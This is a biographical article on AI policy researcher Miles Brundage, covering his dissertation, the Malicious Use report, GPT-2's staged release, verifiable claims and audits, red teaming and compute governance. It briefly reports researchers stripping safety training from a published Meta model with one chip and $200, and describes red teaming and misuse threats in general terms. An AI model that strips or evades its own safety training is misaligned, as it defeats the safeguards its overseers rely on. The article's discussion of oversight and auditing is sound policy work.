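# Miles Brundage: career and work in AI policy

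## ARPA-E, Arizona State and Oxford (to 2018)

Miles Brundage is an American researcher who works on AI policy. He started in energy policy in Washington, moved to AI around the time of his doctorate at Arizona State University, and spent two years at Oxford before joining OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2018. He left OpenAI in October 2024 and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit he co-founded that promotes outside audits of the leading AI companies. Most of the dates below come from his website.

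| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| Two years, before graduate school | Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E) |
| By 2014 to December 2019 | Doctoral student, Arizona State University |
| 2016 to 2018 | Research Fellow, Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford |
| 2018 to October 2024 | OpenAI: Research Scientist, then Head of Policy Research, then Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness |
| 2018 to 2022 | Member of the AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board at Axon, which makes police equipment |
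| Since late 2024 | Independent researcher, then co-founder and head of AVERI |

AI governance means the laws, company rules, standards and norms that shape how people build and use AI. In his doctoral dissertation, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brundage includes both "hard" governance, such as enforceable laws, and "soft" governance, such as a code of conduct whose only penalty is disapproval. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

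Brundage was still writing his doctoral dissertation when he took the Oxford fellowship, although he has called it a post-doc. His committee approved the dissertation in April 2018, and he received the degree in December 2019. By then he was at OpenAI and had updated the text with events as recent as that November.

### From energy policy to AI

Brundage earned a degree in political science at George Washington University, did several internships in energy policy, and then worked at ARPA-E for two years. The agency funds a portfolio of energy technologies that the US Department of Energy describes as "too early for private-sector investment". His website doesn't list his job title or duties there.

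Brundage turned to AI around 2012. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024), he wrote that "around 12 years ago" he had decided to devote his life to something close to OpenAI's mission of making sure AGI benefits all of humanity. (OpenAI itself was not founded until December 2015.) He explained in a careers podcast interview, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin 2017), that he turned to AI policy because it seemed more neglected than energy policy and could have a very large impact.

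He was still publishing on energy in November 2014, when he contributed the chapter on solar thermal technologies to a book of case studies by Sarewitz, Wigner and colleagues, part of the series *The Rightful Place of Science*. The book argues that energy innovation is slow and unpredictable and that mistakes are unavoidable, but that government still has an essential role. His other work from those years was already about AI. The Consortium for Science, Policy & Outcomes, a research center at Arizona State, lists a 2014 paper on the limits of machine ethics, a 2015 review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and a 2016 workshop paper on modeling AI progress.

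The influence of Brundage's energy work is clearest in his dissertation. He argues that energy policy has shared institutions for debating the future. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) tracks prices and volumes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gathers expert views by a rigorous procedure and reports the remaining uncertainty. People who forecast AI mostly started from scratch each time, and he found "nothing remotely resembling an IPCC or EIA for AI". His best example is "AI: The Next 25 Years", a collection marking an anniversary of the field's main American society in 2005. It contained one passing reference to neural networks, the technique that would soon dominate the field.

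All that modeling has not fixed the climate, so Brundage claims only that disciplined foresight might be necessary for good AI governance, and certainly isn't sufficient. One comparison is weak support even for that claim. Energy analysts can count barrels and kilowatt-hours, but AI researchers don't agree on how to measure progress in their field, and a new institution would not by itself give them a shared measure.

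### The dissertation's argument

David Guston chaired Brundage's doctoral committee. He had helped develop "anticipatory governance", a forerunner of responsible research and innovation (RRI), the framework Brundage adopted. The other members were Erik Fisher, Lauren Keeler and Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher and twice Brundage's co-author. Bryson thought careful engineering could avoid many of the disasters described in Bostrom's book. Brundage cites her on this, and in the acknowledgments he also thanks Bostrom, who was then his colleague at Oxford.

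Responsible research and innovation (RRI) came out of arguments over genetically modified crops, nanotechnology and the Human Genome Project, and the European Union built it into its research funding. Brundage uses the 2013 version by Jack Stilgoe and colleagues, which has four dimensions for judging how a technology is governed. Anticipation means exploring many plausible futures rather than relying on a single forecast. Reflexivity means being aware of one's own assumptions. Inclusion means giving the people a technology affects some say over it, and responsiveness means changing course as a result of the other three.

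AI did badly on every count. Forecasts shared no common method. A large survey of AI researchers had found that they tended to think their colleagues agreed with them about timelines, when views differed widely. On inclusion, Brundage contrasts NASA's public forums on asteroids, where a representative sample of lay people worked through scenarios and questioned experts, with the White House's AI workshops of 2016, which were mostly lectures with questions afterward. The much-praised Asilomar Principles of 2017 called for researchers to build "beneficial intelligence", which gives engineers very little to do differently. The survey result is the strongest evidence here. Overall, these are judgments more than measurements, made by an insider who had helped at a NASA forum and attended two of the White House workshops.

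His own addition to RRI starts from the idea that AI is a general purpose technology. Economists use the term for inventions like electricity or the computer, which spread through the whole economy and lead to further inventions. On one influential account, there have been only about two dozen in history, and each must have a distinct technical core. AI may not have one, since the field covers methods as different as tree search and reinforcement learning. Brundage concedes that this is the most questionable criterion and concludes only that AI "plausibly counts".

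Generality matters for governance because the developer of a general system cannot list everything people will do with it. Copies cost almost nothing and nobody can recall a published model, so the decision to publish matters a great deal. Brundage wants norms for that decision to be central to responsible AI research. His main example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019. One public website was running the largest version within an hour of its release.

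Cooperation matters because restraint by one lab achieves little if another publishes an equivalent system the next month. Computing power and talent were concentrated in a few organizations, so at least fewer parties had to agree. But that concentration also worried Brundage, because capable AI could let a small group turn capital directly into labor.

### Oxford: scenarios, surveys and models

The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded and led, was a research group at Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects and the largest risks to them. As a fellow there, Brundage tried using scenario planning, expert elicitation (the structured questioning of specialists) and formal modeling to make arguments about AI's future more disciplined. After he left, he remained a research affiliate during his time at OpenAI, according to *Dr. Miles Brundage*, a biography by the think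 tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

The scenario workshop took place at the institute in June 2017, with Keeler as co-facilitator and eleven participants, most of them white, male and expert. They sorted Post-it notes to arrive at two axes. One ran from competition to cooperation between AI developers, and the other measured "securitization", the degree to which governments treat AI as a security matter. The axes defined four worlds. The securitized, cooperative world resembled arms control, and the group assigned to the securitized, competitive world never named it. With low securitization, the cooperative world was called the "Nice Happy-Clappy World" and the competitive one "The Market for AI".

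The most useful result was the separation of the axes, which earlier discussions had tended to conflate. Brundage had predicted that participants would become less confident about their expected futures, but their average confidence barely changed, going from 58.75 to 58.59 on a scale where 0 is a random choice and 100 is full confidence. The group was so small that only a very large effect would have been detectable. Discussing the axes also took most of the time, so the scenarios were only sketched.

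He then checked whether well-known policy work had already addressed this topic. He searched the White House's 2016 AI report and a 2017 policy primer by the law professor Ryan Calo for relevant terms, and found that neither contained the word "terrorist". A word search is a crude test, and both documents touch on cybersecurity, but the result suggests that leading policy documents of the time offered little guidance for a world in which governments see AI mainly as a security issue.

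The same workshop also served as an expert elicitation, with nine participants answering a 37-question survey before and after it. Eight described the AI community as mostly open with its research, and the ninth called it fully open. Asked how open it should be in future, two chose completely open, one mostly open, two an even mixture and four mostly closed. Brundage hypothesizes from this that AI experts agree about the field's present norms but disagree about where it should go. The openness answers fit that hypothesis, but the answers to another question in the survey fit it less well. Asked how concentrated AI capabilities already were, five said highly concentrated, three said an even mix and one said mostly distributed.

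Formal modeling went worse at first. With David Kristoffersson, who did much of the software engineering, Brundage built an agent-based model, a simulation in which many simple software agents interact by set rules. The agents represented AI developers, each with some capabilities it could share, such as algorithms, and some it couldn't, such as hardware budgets and skilled staff. They first struggled with a basic question, how sharing would change each developer's capabilities. If one developer has capabilities worth 10, another has 20, and they share everything, a "Leader" rule raises both to 20. An "All" rule gives both the sum, 30, even though they know many of the same things. A "Proportional" rule gives each some part of what the others share.

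Brundage had no data for choosing between the rules, and it was not obvious what to measure at the end. He used the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, but it is zero whether both developers end on 20 or both end on 30. Capabilities in the simulation often rose sharply for no plausible reason, sometimes because a bug added shared knowledge back to the developer who had shared it. He never finished the model. He says he learned from the failure how little anyone had worked out about openness, which is probably true, though it also makes the failure look a little better.

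The second model used game theory and has held up better. A 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modeled competing AI developers skimping on safety to win a race. Brundage read this as a Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether a Stag Hunt might fit better. In both games, each side gets *a* if both cooperate and *d* if both defect. If only one defects, it gets *b* and the other gets *c*.

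- In a Prisoner's Dilemma, *b > a > d > c*. Defecting pays whatever the other side does, so both defect and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.
- In a Stag Hunt, *a > b ≥ d > c*. Two hunters can bring down a stag together or each settle for a hare alone. The best reply to cooperation is to cooperate, and the best reply to defection is to defect.

Everything in a Stag Hunt therefore depends on what each side expects of the other. If *p* is the probability that the other side cooperates, a little algebra shows that cooperating pays when

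*p > (d − c) / [(a − b) + (d − c)]*

With made-up payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 for *a*, *b*, *d* and *c*, a country would have to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would cooperate before it cooperated itself. Anything that raises trust or lowers that threshold makes cooperation more likely, which is why Brundage so strongly emphasizes ways for states to signal their intentions.

He gives several reasons to think AI could be a Stag Hunt. Many countries can have the same software at once and all gain from it, and they could develop it jointly. A country that falls behind may still be able to defend itself, and rivals who meet repeatedly have reason to fear retaliation. These reasons don't settle the question, because nobody has measured the payoffs. If a decisive lead in AI were worth more than a shared success, *b* would exceed *a* and the pessimists would be right. Brundage calls the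 analysis preliminary, and he offers one researcher's favorable comment as evidence that it helped anyone.

He raised the same worry with a wider audience in June 2017 as the first guest on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on careers with social impact. The episode accompanied a guide to careers in AI policy that he had written for the organization. He told the host, Rob Wiblin, that researchers were making progress on technical safety but had paid less attention to why a company or country in a race would use the results. He suggested giving developers access to the latest breakthroughs or computing power if they submitted to safety monitoring, so that they would have more to lose by defecting. He admitted that the idea was "not fully worked out". Years later, he took up the question of who checks the developers in his work at AVERI.

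He wanted governments to hire people who understood AI, but he feared that a rush to put governments in charge would make the race worse. He thought the labs were a good place for policy people to work because they could see problems as they arose, and he went to work at one the following year.

### The Malicious Use report

The other elicitation took place earlier, in February 2017, and led to his best-known work of the period. He and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired a two-day workshop called "Bad Actors and Artificial Intelligence", attended by about three dozen specialists in fields from machine learning to counterterrorism. Participants discussed threats on the first day and remedies on the second. The organizers then surveyed them on which remedies would be useful and which were feasible. Participants agreed almost unanimously on some remedies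 but disagreed deeply over others.

A year of drafting followed, with dozens of outside experts commenting. Brundage, Avin and two dozen co-authors published "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" on February 20, 2018. The report sorts threats into three domains:

- digital security, for example automated hacking and tailored phishing emails
- physical security, for example attacks with weaponized consumer drones
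- political security, for example mass surveillance and fabricated video or text

Its four main recommendations are mild. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should take seriously that others can misuse their work, and let that influence what they study and how they share it. The field should borrow practices from areas with more experience of such problems, especially computer security. More kinds of people should join the discussion.

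Even so, reviewers of the drafts objected to anything that touched on openness. Brundage found that AI researchers were happy to speculate about misuse but wary of any change to publication norms. He and the other lead authors kept the subject in and accepted some controversy.

The report received wide press coverage, and its main website had more than 70,000 visits by the time he wrote about the reception in his dissertation. Readers cared most about hacking and fake news. By his account, the report did not appear to directly change publication norms or other behavior, which began to change faster only in 2019, with GPT-2.

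The report's predictions have a mixed record. Participants in the workshop foresaw fake media in general but missed one of its ugliest uses, pasting people's faces into pornography as revenge. These "deepfake" videos began to spread online only shortly before publication. The report did warn about machine-written text, a year before GPT-2 made it a pressing issue for OpenAI.

### Scoring his own forecasts

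Expert elicitation only works if there are experts, and it is far from clear that anyone is an expert on the future of AI. The dissertation suggests finding out by having people make forecasts and scoring them later. Brundage had already tried this with his own forecasts. In January 2017 he published predictions for the year, with a confidence level for each. Twelve months later he graded them in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018), with help from two specialists, Marc Bellemare on Atari games and Sebastian Ruder on transfer learning (reusing what a system learned on one task for another).

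His measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Eleven forecasts came due:

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score between 300% and 500% of a human tester's | 80% | True | 0.04 |
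| Best median Atari score between 400% and 500% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score between 1,500% and 4,000% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| No human-level or superintelligent AI | 95% | True | 0.0025 |
| Superhuman play at Montezuma's Revenge, a hard Atari game | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Superhuman play in Labyrinth, a DeepMind test environment | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Impressive transfer learning | 70% | False | 0.49 |
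| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| No human defeats the Go program AlphaGo | 90% | True | 0.01 |
| A top-three StarCraft bot uses deep learning | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| An Atari agent matches an earlier one with 5% of the data | 70% | True | 0.09 |

The errors total 2.3225, an average of 0.211 over eleven forecasts. Brundage reports .22 because the formula he printed has twelve terms. The extra term is a miss at 60%, in the position of a sub-forecast about transfer learning that he had marked "N/A" and said he was leaving out. Including it raises the score to 0.2235, which makes his forecasts look slightly less accurate than they were.

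Either way, as he says, he beat chance "but barely". That margin depends on two forecasts he called freebies, the one on human-level AI outright and the AlphaGo one in retrospect. Without them, the other nine average 0.257, slightly worse than a coin flip. A single system, Ape-X, settled both median Atari forecasts with a score of 434%, but it used far more computation than earlier systems. The best result on comparable resources was 223%. Bellemare thought all three Atari score forecasts would have failed on a like-for-like basis, which would raise the total to about 0.30. Brundage reported the objection in full but still counted the forecasts as true, since he hadn't attached any condition about computing power when he made them.

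Brundage overestimated progress in all four of the forecasts he got wrong. He warned against reading too much into this, because some of the forecasts had no upper limit and so could only miss in that direction. He also thought it riskier to underestimate AI than to overestimate it. He found that extending trend lines had worked well, but that trusting a few bullish experts or assuming a fashionable research area was about to produce results had not. Eleven forecasts, several of them about the same set of games, can't show much about anyone's skill, and he said that nobody knew how predictable AI progress was.

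He became less confident in his own forecasts and more skeptical of people who never publish theirs. He promised to seek out doubters and ended the post with "To be continued", to which he assigned 70% confidence. It was still the latest post on that blog in June 2026.

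## Policy research at OpenAI (2018 to 2024)

Brundage worked at OpenAI for a little over six years. He began as a research scientist on the Policy team, where he studied AI's effects on society, including its malicious uses. He then became Head of Policy Research, and finally Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. He lists the posts in this order on his website but doesn't say there when he moved between them.

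In his later jobs at OpenAI, Brundage led teams, first Policy Research and then AGI Readiness. He also advised the company's executives and board. "AGI readiness" is his shorthand for being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially, and he distinguished OpenAI's readiness from the world's. Pamela Mishkin led a sub-team on economic research. By his own account, Brundage managed dozens of people over the years and helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies on reviewing what its staff publish. His work on those policies was related to his dissertation, which called for norms on publication.

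### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI put that idea into practice in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 and published only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the larger versions, which wrote coherent text more reliably, to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It chose a staged release, which means publishing smaller versions of a model first so that researchers can study misuse between releases. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the timetable. Sizes are in parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

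| 2019 | Version published | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement of GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, to help people and software learn to detect it |
| August | 774 million | The first edition of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | The updated report |

Four outside institutions studied GPT-2 during the delay. Cornell University tested how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation. A terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use the model, and the University of Oregon examined it for bias. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after the model was retrained on a specialized subject. OpenAI gave its partners the model under a non-commercial agreement, a secure interface for sampling from it, or both. The Cornell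 researchers found that successive increases in the model's size did less and less to make its text harder for people to detect, which weakened the case for holding back the largest version.

OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible abusers into three tiers. Low-skilled people discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little understanding of the technology, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Programmers of moderate skill had built GPT-2 bots for Reddit and Discord, though the team saw little immediate risk of a finished malicious product. The top tier was well-funded groups such as state-sponsored hackers. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2, but it could hardly observe this tier, so its reassuring findings apply mainly to the people least able to do damage.

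By November, further delay would have achieved little because students in Munich and at Brown University had already replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, the Munich student, decided against publishing his copy after talking to other researchers. The Brown group published theirs, partly to show that GPT-2 could be replicated.

Many academic researchers had objected from the start. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) recounts that they called OpenAI's warnings overblown or disingenuous. Some suspected a publicity stunt, since OpenAI had demonstrated the model to selected news outlets while withholding it. One AI publication wrote an open letter urging full release. The critics turned out to be right that GPT-2 would do little visible harm, but OpenAI couldn't have known that in February. Nobody can say whether the nine-month delay prevented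 any harm, because there was no immediate release to compare it with.

### The 2025 argument about GPT-2

Brundage and OpenAI disagreed about this history in March 2025, some months after he left. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, so the only way to practice for it was to treat existing systems, such as GPT-2, with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It now expects continuous progress and says the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from it, which it calls "iterative deployment".

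Brundage praised most of the document but objected to this passage in posts on X, which Nolan quotes. He wrote that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He said none of the caution depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He worried more about the burden of proof, arguing that a company will "just keep shipping" if it treats concerns as alarmist until someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

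The 2019 record supports Brundage on the narrower point. OpenAI's stated reason at the time, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, was the risk of "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". The 2019 report gives the same kind of reason and describes using findings from smaller models to decide about larger ones. Brundage helped write that report, so it isn't independent evidence, but it predates the argument by more than five years. OpenAI could still be right about the mood inside the company in 2019, since published reasons don't establish what that mood was.

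OpenAI's wording also seems to have changed. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a version in which OpenAI "didn't release the model". By June 2026 the text read "initially didn't release the model", which at least acknowledges the release that Brundage was defending. thezvi also defends the original caution, arguing that the fears look silly in hindsight but that going step by step allows them to be tested while it is still possible to stop. However, stopping is possible only for versions that have not yet been published.

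### Promises that outsiders can check

With GPT-2, the public had to rely on OpenAI's word about the risks. The problem went beyond OpenAI, as more than 80 AI organizations had published non-binding ethical principles and outsiders had little means of telling whether a company followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) compares this with air travel, where passengers trust the technologies, laws and institutions that support safety rather than the manufacturer's publicity.

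"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" called on developers to make verifiable claims, which are statements that outsiders can check with evidence, even if the evidence doesn't prove them. Such claims also help with the Stag Hunt that Brundage had studied at Oxford, since a developer has much more reason to trust a rival's promise to cooperate if somebody can check it.

The paper grew out of a workshop in April 2019 and makes ten recommendations, in three groups:

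- *Institutional mechanisms* change people's incentives or make their behavior easier to see. One is the sharing of AI incidents. A company that admits a failure suffers the embarrassment alone while everyone else gets the lesson, so the authors suggest that a neutral third party collect reports in confidence and remove the names.
- *Software mechanisms* provide evidence about a particular system. An audit trail, for example, is a log of the steps in a system's design, testing and operation, much like an aircraft's flight recorder. Nuclear power had detailed standards for such logs and AI had none.
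- *Hardware mechanisms* concern the physical machines. The authors ask at least one lab to measure in great detail the computing power that a single project uses. An auditor who found that a company owned far more computing power than it had reported using could then ask what the rest was doing.

The last of these is harder than it sounds because chips calculate at different levels of precision. An operation on 8-bit numbers needs different hardware from one on 64-bit numbers, so a simple count of operations can mislead anyone comparing two labs.

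The first recommendation was about third-party auditing. Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret, such as personal data or details that would help someone misuse a system, but secrecy also lets them evade scrutiny. An independent auditor with privileged access could check a company's claims without making everything public. Brundage and colleagues thought the auditor might be a body with government-backed powers to punish, a set of government agencies, or a private expert organization. They also listed a weaker form, in which a company audits itself and publishes some of the results.

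Brundage and his coauthors asked only for a task force to research how to conduct and fund such audits, because nobody had established methods for auditing AI and it wasn't clear who should pay. They insisted that private audits should complement government regulation, not replace it. They also hoped that concern for reputation would help keep auditors honest, as in financial accounting. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because a company that pays for its own audit can usually also choose the auditor. Brundage returned to the subject in 2026 with a much more detailed paper at AVERI.

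### The Axon ethics board

From 2018, Brundage also provided the kind of outside scrutiny he was writing about, as a member of the AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board at Axon, the maker of the Taser. The board could only advise, but its members believed they had influenced several decisions, including Axon's decisions to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media.

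Brundage resigned from Axon's AI Ethics Board in protest on June 6, 2022, along with eight other members. His website says only that he served through 2022. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) gives their reasons. A few weeks earlier, the board had voted 8–4 against a narrow trial of Taser-armed drones, in which police would use one only where it might keep them from firing a gun. Then on June 2, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a far larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by cameras streaming live video.

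The board had spent more than a year on Taser drones but had never considered them as a response to mass shootings, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Members had pleaded with Axon to hold back. They objected to the surveillance, thought the drones had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings, and said Axon had broken its commitment to consult them. The statement doesn't record how each member voted earlier on the narrower trial, but only eight opposed it and nine people resigned, so at least one of the nine had been willing to let it go ahead.

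Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had compared the drones to fire sprinklers. On the day of the resignations, he said he had meant to start a conversation and was pausing the project, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. The resignations thus had more effect than the board's vote, though perhaps only briefly, since Axon had bought a maker of military drones by September 2023.

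### Red teaming and system cards

Red teaming, another recommendation of the 2020 paper, became routine at OpenAI. It means having people try to make a system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses. Brundage credits his teams with starting OpenAI's external red teaming program and with driving its first several system cards, which are public reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. He doesn't claim to have done either personally, or specify which cards he means. OpenAI points to the cards for GPT-4, GPT-4V, GPT-4o and o1.

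*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes how OpenAI works with specialists from outside the company to assess what its technology can do and what could go wrong. They may test a model alone or a whole system, which also includes things like the interface and the data people enter. Their findings inform OpenAI's evaluations and risk assessments.

The GPT-2 partnerships had worked much the same way on a small scale. Middlebury's researchers reported on how extremists could misuse the model and on ways to detect its output, and OpenAI considered such findings when deciding whether to publish the next larger version.

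Brundage and colleagues had written that having a red team makes a lab's safety claims more credible only if good methods exist and the lab demonstrably uses them. They also warned that if every company tested in the same way, they might all overlook the same flaws. The company that builds a model also writes its system card, so readers have to trust the company's account of what the testers found. An auditor with access to the underlying results could check that account.

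### The case for governing chips

Computing power, or "compute", was one theme among several in 2020. In February 2024, Sastry, Heim and colleagues devoted a long paper to it, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that it is the most practical AI input for governments to regulate. Data and algorithms, the other technical inputs, are easy to copy. The specialized chips used to train large models differ from them in four ways.

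AI chips are *detectable* because training uses so many of them. Amazon had announced a supercomputer with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the supercomputer needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A building that uses this much power is hard to hide, although finding it does not reveal what is running inside.

Chips are *excludable* because whoever holds one can stop others from using it, and a chip running one job can't run another. By contrast, the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

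Chips are *quantifiable*, because officials can count them and look up their speed. This reasoning is more convincing for the hardware a company owns than for the amount it used on a project, which had no standard measure according to Brundage's 2020 paper.

Finally, few companies make the chips. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-center graphics chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML made the most advanced machines for printing them.

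Three kinds of policy follow. Governments could improve *visibility*, for instance by requiring cloud companies to report very large training runs or by keeping an international register of chips. They could change the *allocation* of computing power to favor beneficial projects. They could also use computing power for *enforcement*, by limiting how many chips can link together or by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. Brundage and his coauthors present these as possibilities and say they disagree about which, if any, are desirable.

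The authors also expect governments to regulate how people use AI, but they think this would come too late for the worst dangers. Running a copy of a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so a stolen or published model could spread to users whom no regulator can find.

They want controls to apply only to industrial-scale computing, and they cite the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a US executive order of October 2023. Renting that much computing power, they say, would cost "no less than \$100 million", far beyond a university lab or a start-up. Their own figures imply a good deal more:

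*cost = operations ÷ (operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

They assume 990 trillion operations per second, 30% utilization and \$5.60 per hour. At those rates, \$100 million buys about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, their estimate for GPT-4. A training run at the threshold would cost about \$520 million. The correction strengthens their argument because it makes the rule even less likely to apply to a small developer.

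"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" acknowledges many risks. Monitoring could expose private information and trade secrets. Control over chips could entrench authoritarian governments or let powerful companies use regulation for their own benefit, and a remote off-switch would attract hackers. Countries that lose access have a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply chain. Some dangerous systems may also need little computing power. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took about a hundredth as much as GPT-4, and researchers had removed the safety training from one of Meta's published models with a single chip and \$200.

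The most serious problem Sastry and colleagues concede is that better algorithms and cheaper hardware steadily reduce the computing power needed to reach any given level of ability. They reply that the most capable models of the day will still need enormous amounts, so regulators can still reach the few companies that build them. If they are right, controls on chips mainly delay weaker actors. They accept this and suggest using the most powerful, governable systems to build defenses before those actors catch up. Their case then depends on someone building those defenses, which controls on chips can't guarantee.

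### Collaborators and credit

Brundage's own share in this work is easier to establish for the papers than for the programs that his teams ran.

| Work | Number of authors | Brundage's part |
|---|---|---|
| Solaiman and colleagues, on GPT-2 | 15 | Second, in descending order of contribution |
| Brundage and colleagues, on verifiable claims | 59 | First-named of five lead authors who contributed equally |
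| Sastry and colleagues, on computing power | 19 | Fifth of eight primary authors, in approximate order of contribution |
| Red teaming program and first system cards | None listed | Led the teams responsible, by his own account |

Brundage is the only person who worked on all three papers. Irene Solaiman led the GPT-2 report, which lists Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, also of OpenAI, directly after Brundage. He led the 2020 paper with Shahar Avin, Haydn Belfield, Jasmine Wang and Gretchen Krueger. He and Avin had earlier run the workshop that led to the Malicious Use report.

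Nine of Brundage's 2020 co-authors also worked on the paper on computing power, including Avin, Belfield, Gillian Hadfield, Cullen O'Keefe and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Girish Sastry of OpenAI and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI contributed most to the paper. Brundage and four of the paper's other authors worked at OpenAI, one of the companies that such rules would cover.

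## Leaving OpenAI (October 2024)

On Wednesday, October 23, 2024, Brundage announced that he would leave OpenAI at the end of that week. He explained why in a long Substack post and a shorter message to colleagues. His statement that the company was splitting up his AGI Readiness team made the headlines.

### His reasons

Brundage wanted to influence AI from outside the industry. He had no time at OpenAI for several research topics he considered important. The company had also become so prominent, and its output so closely scrutinized, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He conceded that some limits on publishing are reasonable in industry, but said that for him "the constraints have become too much".

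His second reason was to reduce his own bias. He thought it was hard to be impartial about an organization while working closely with its people every day, and he said the public is right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. He had tried to be fair but was sure he had still been somewhat biased.

Third, he had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI. He had already told the executives and the board a fair amount about what the company needed to do. He declined to say which of the three reasons mattered most.

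Brundage believed that AI was improving very quickly, but he complains later in the post that people often dismiss warnings about this as hype when they come from an AI company. This helps explain his first two reasons for leaving. He would lose some inside information, but he didn't think this mattered much, because he saw no large gap at the time between what the labs had and what the public could use.

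### Two kinds of readiness

As Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, Brundage had come to distinguish between OpenAI's ability to handle increasingly powerful AI responsibly and the world's ability to manage it, including by regulating OpenAI and its competitors. He thought he could do more about the world's ability from outside the company.

Brundage concluded that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab (one developing the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day) was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this. A company without adequate safeguards for AGI in 2024 could still have them by the time it built AGI. He said that would depend on how safety culture developed, how regulation changed companies' incentives and how hard safety turned out to be. He counted recent additions to OpenAI's board as progress, but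 thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him in AI policy for the rest of his career.

News reports quoted the verdict much more often than the qualification. For example, *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*, a CNBC story published by NBC DFW, includes the verdict but omits the qualification.

The verdict is also hard to test. Brundage thought the term AGI encouraged people to imagine a single threshold, when capabilities come in degrees, and his team had been working on a scale of "levels of AI" that he hoped to publish. But he didn't say in the post what a ready company or a ready world would look like, so nobody could score this claim the way he had scored his forecasts for 2017.

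### His policy views in October 2024

Brundage wanted policymakers to act faster, and this had changed his mind about forecasting. A few years earlier, he had told effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, that predicting when AI would reach various abilities might not be the best use of their time. He argued that many worthwhile policies made sense whatever the date. He still believed this about the policies in 2024, but he had concluded that most policymakers won't act unless someone credibly shows them that a problem is urgent. He pointed to the many pandemic warnings that went unheeded before COVID. He now valued forecasting mainly as a way to persuade policymakers, though he admitted that governments might still move slowly even if forecasts became very rigorous.

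Brundage wrote that some actions needed no further research. He said Congress should properly fund the US AI Safety Institute, so that the government could think clearly about AI, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which is responsible for tracking advanced chips after export.

Brundage's views on China differed most from prevailing opinion. Obsolete's *End of an Era*, a newsletter article about his resignation, lists OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner among those arguing that democracies must win a race to build superhuman AI. Brundage thought a zero-sum race between democracies and autocracies would make companies more likely to cut corners on safety and security. He thought it would also make an attack on Taiwan more likely, because so much of the chip supply chain is there. He wanted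 Western countries to find ways to show that their AI did not threaten other countries' safety or the survival of those countries' governments.

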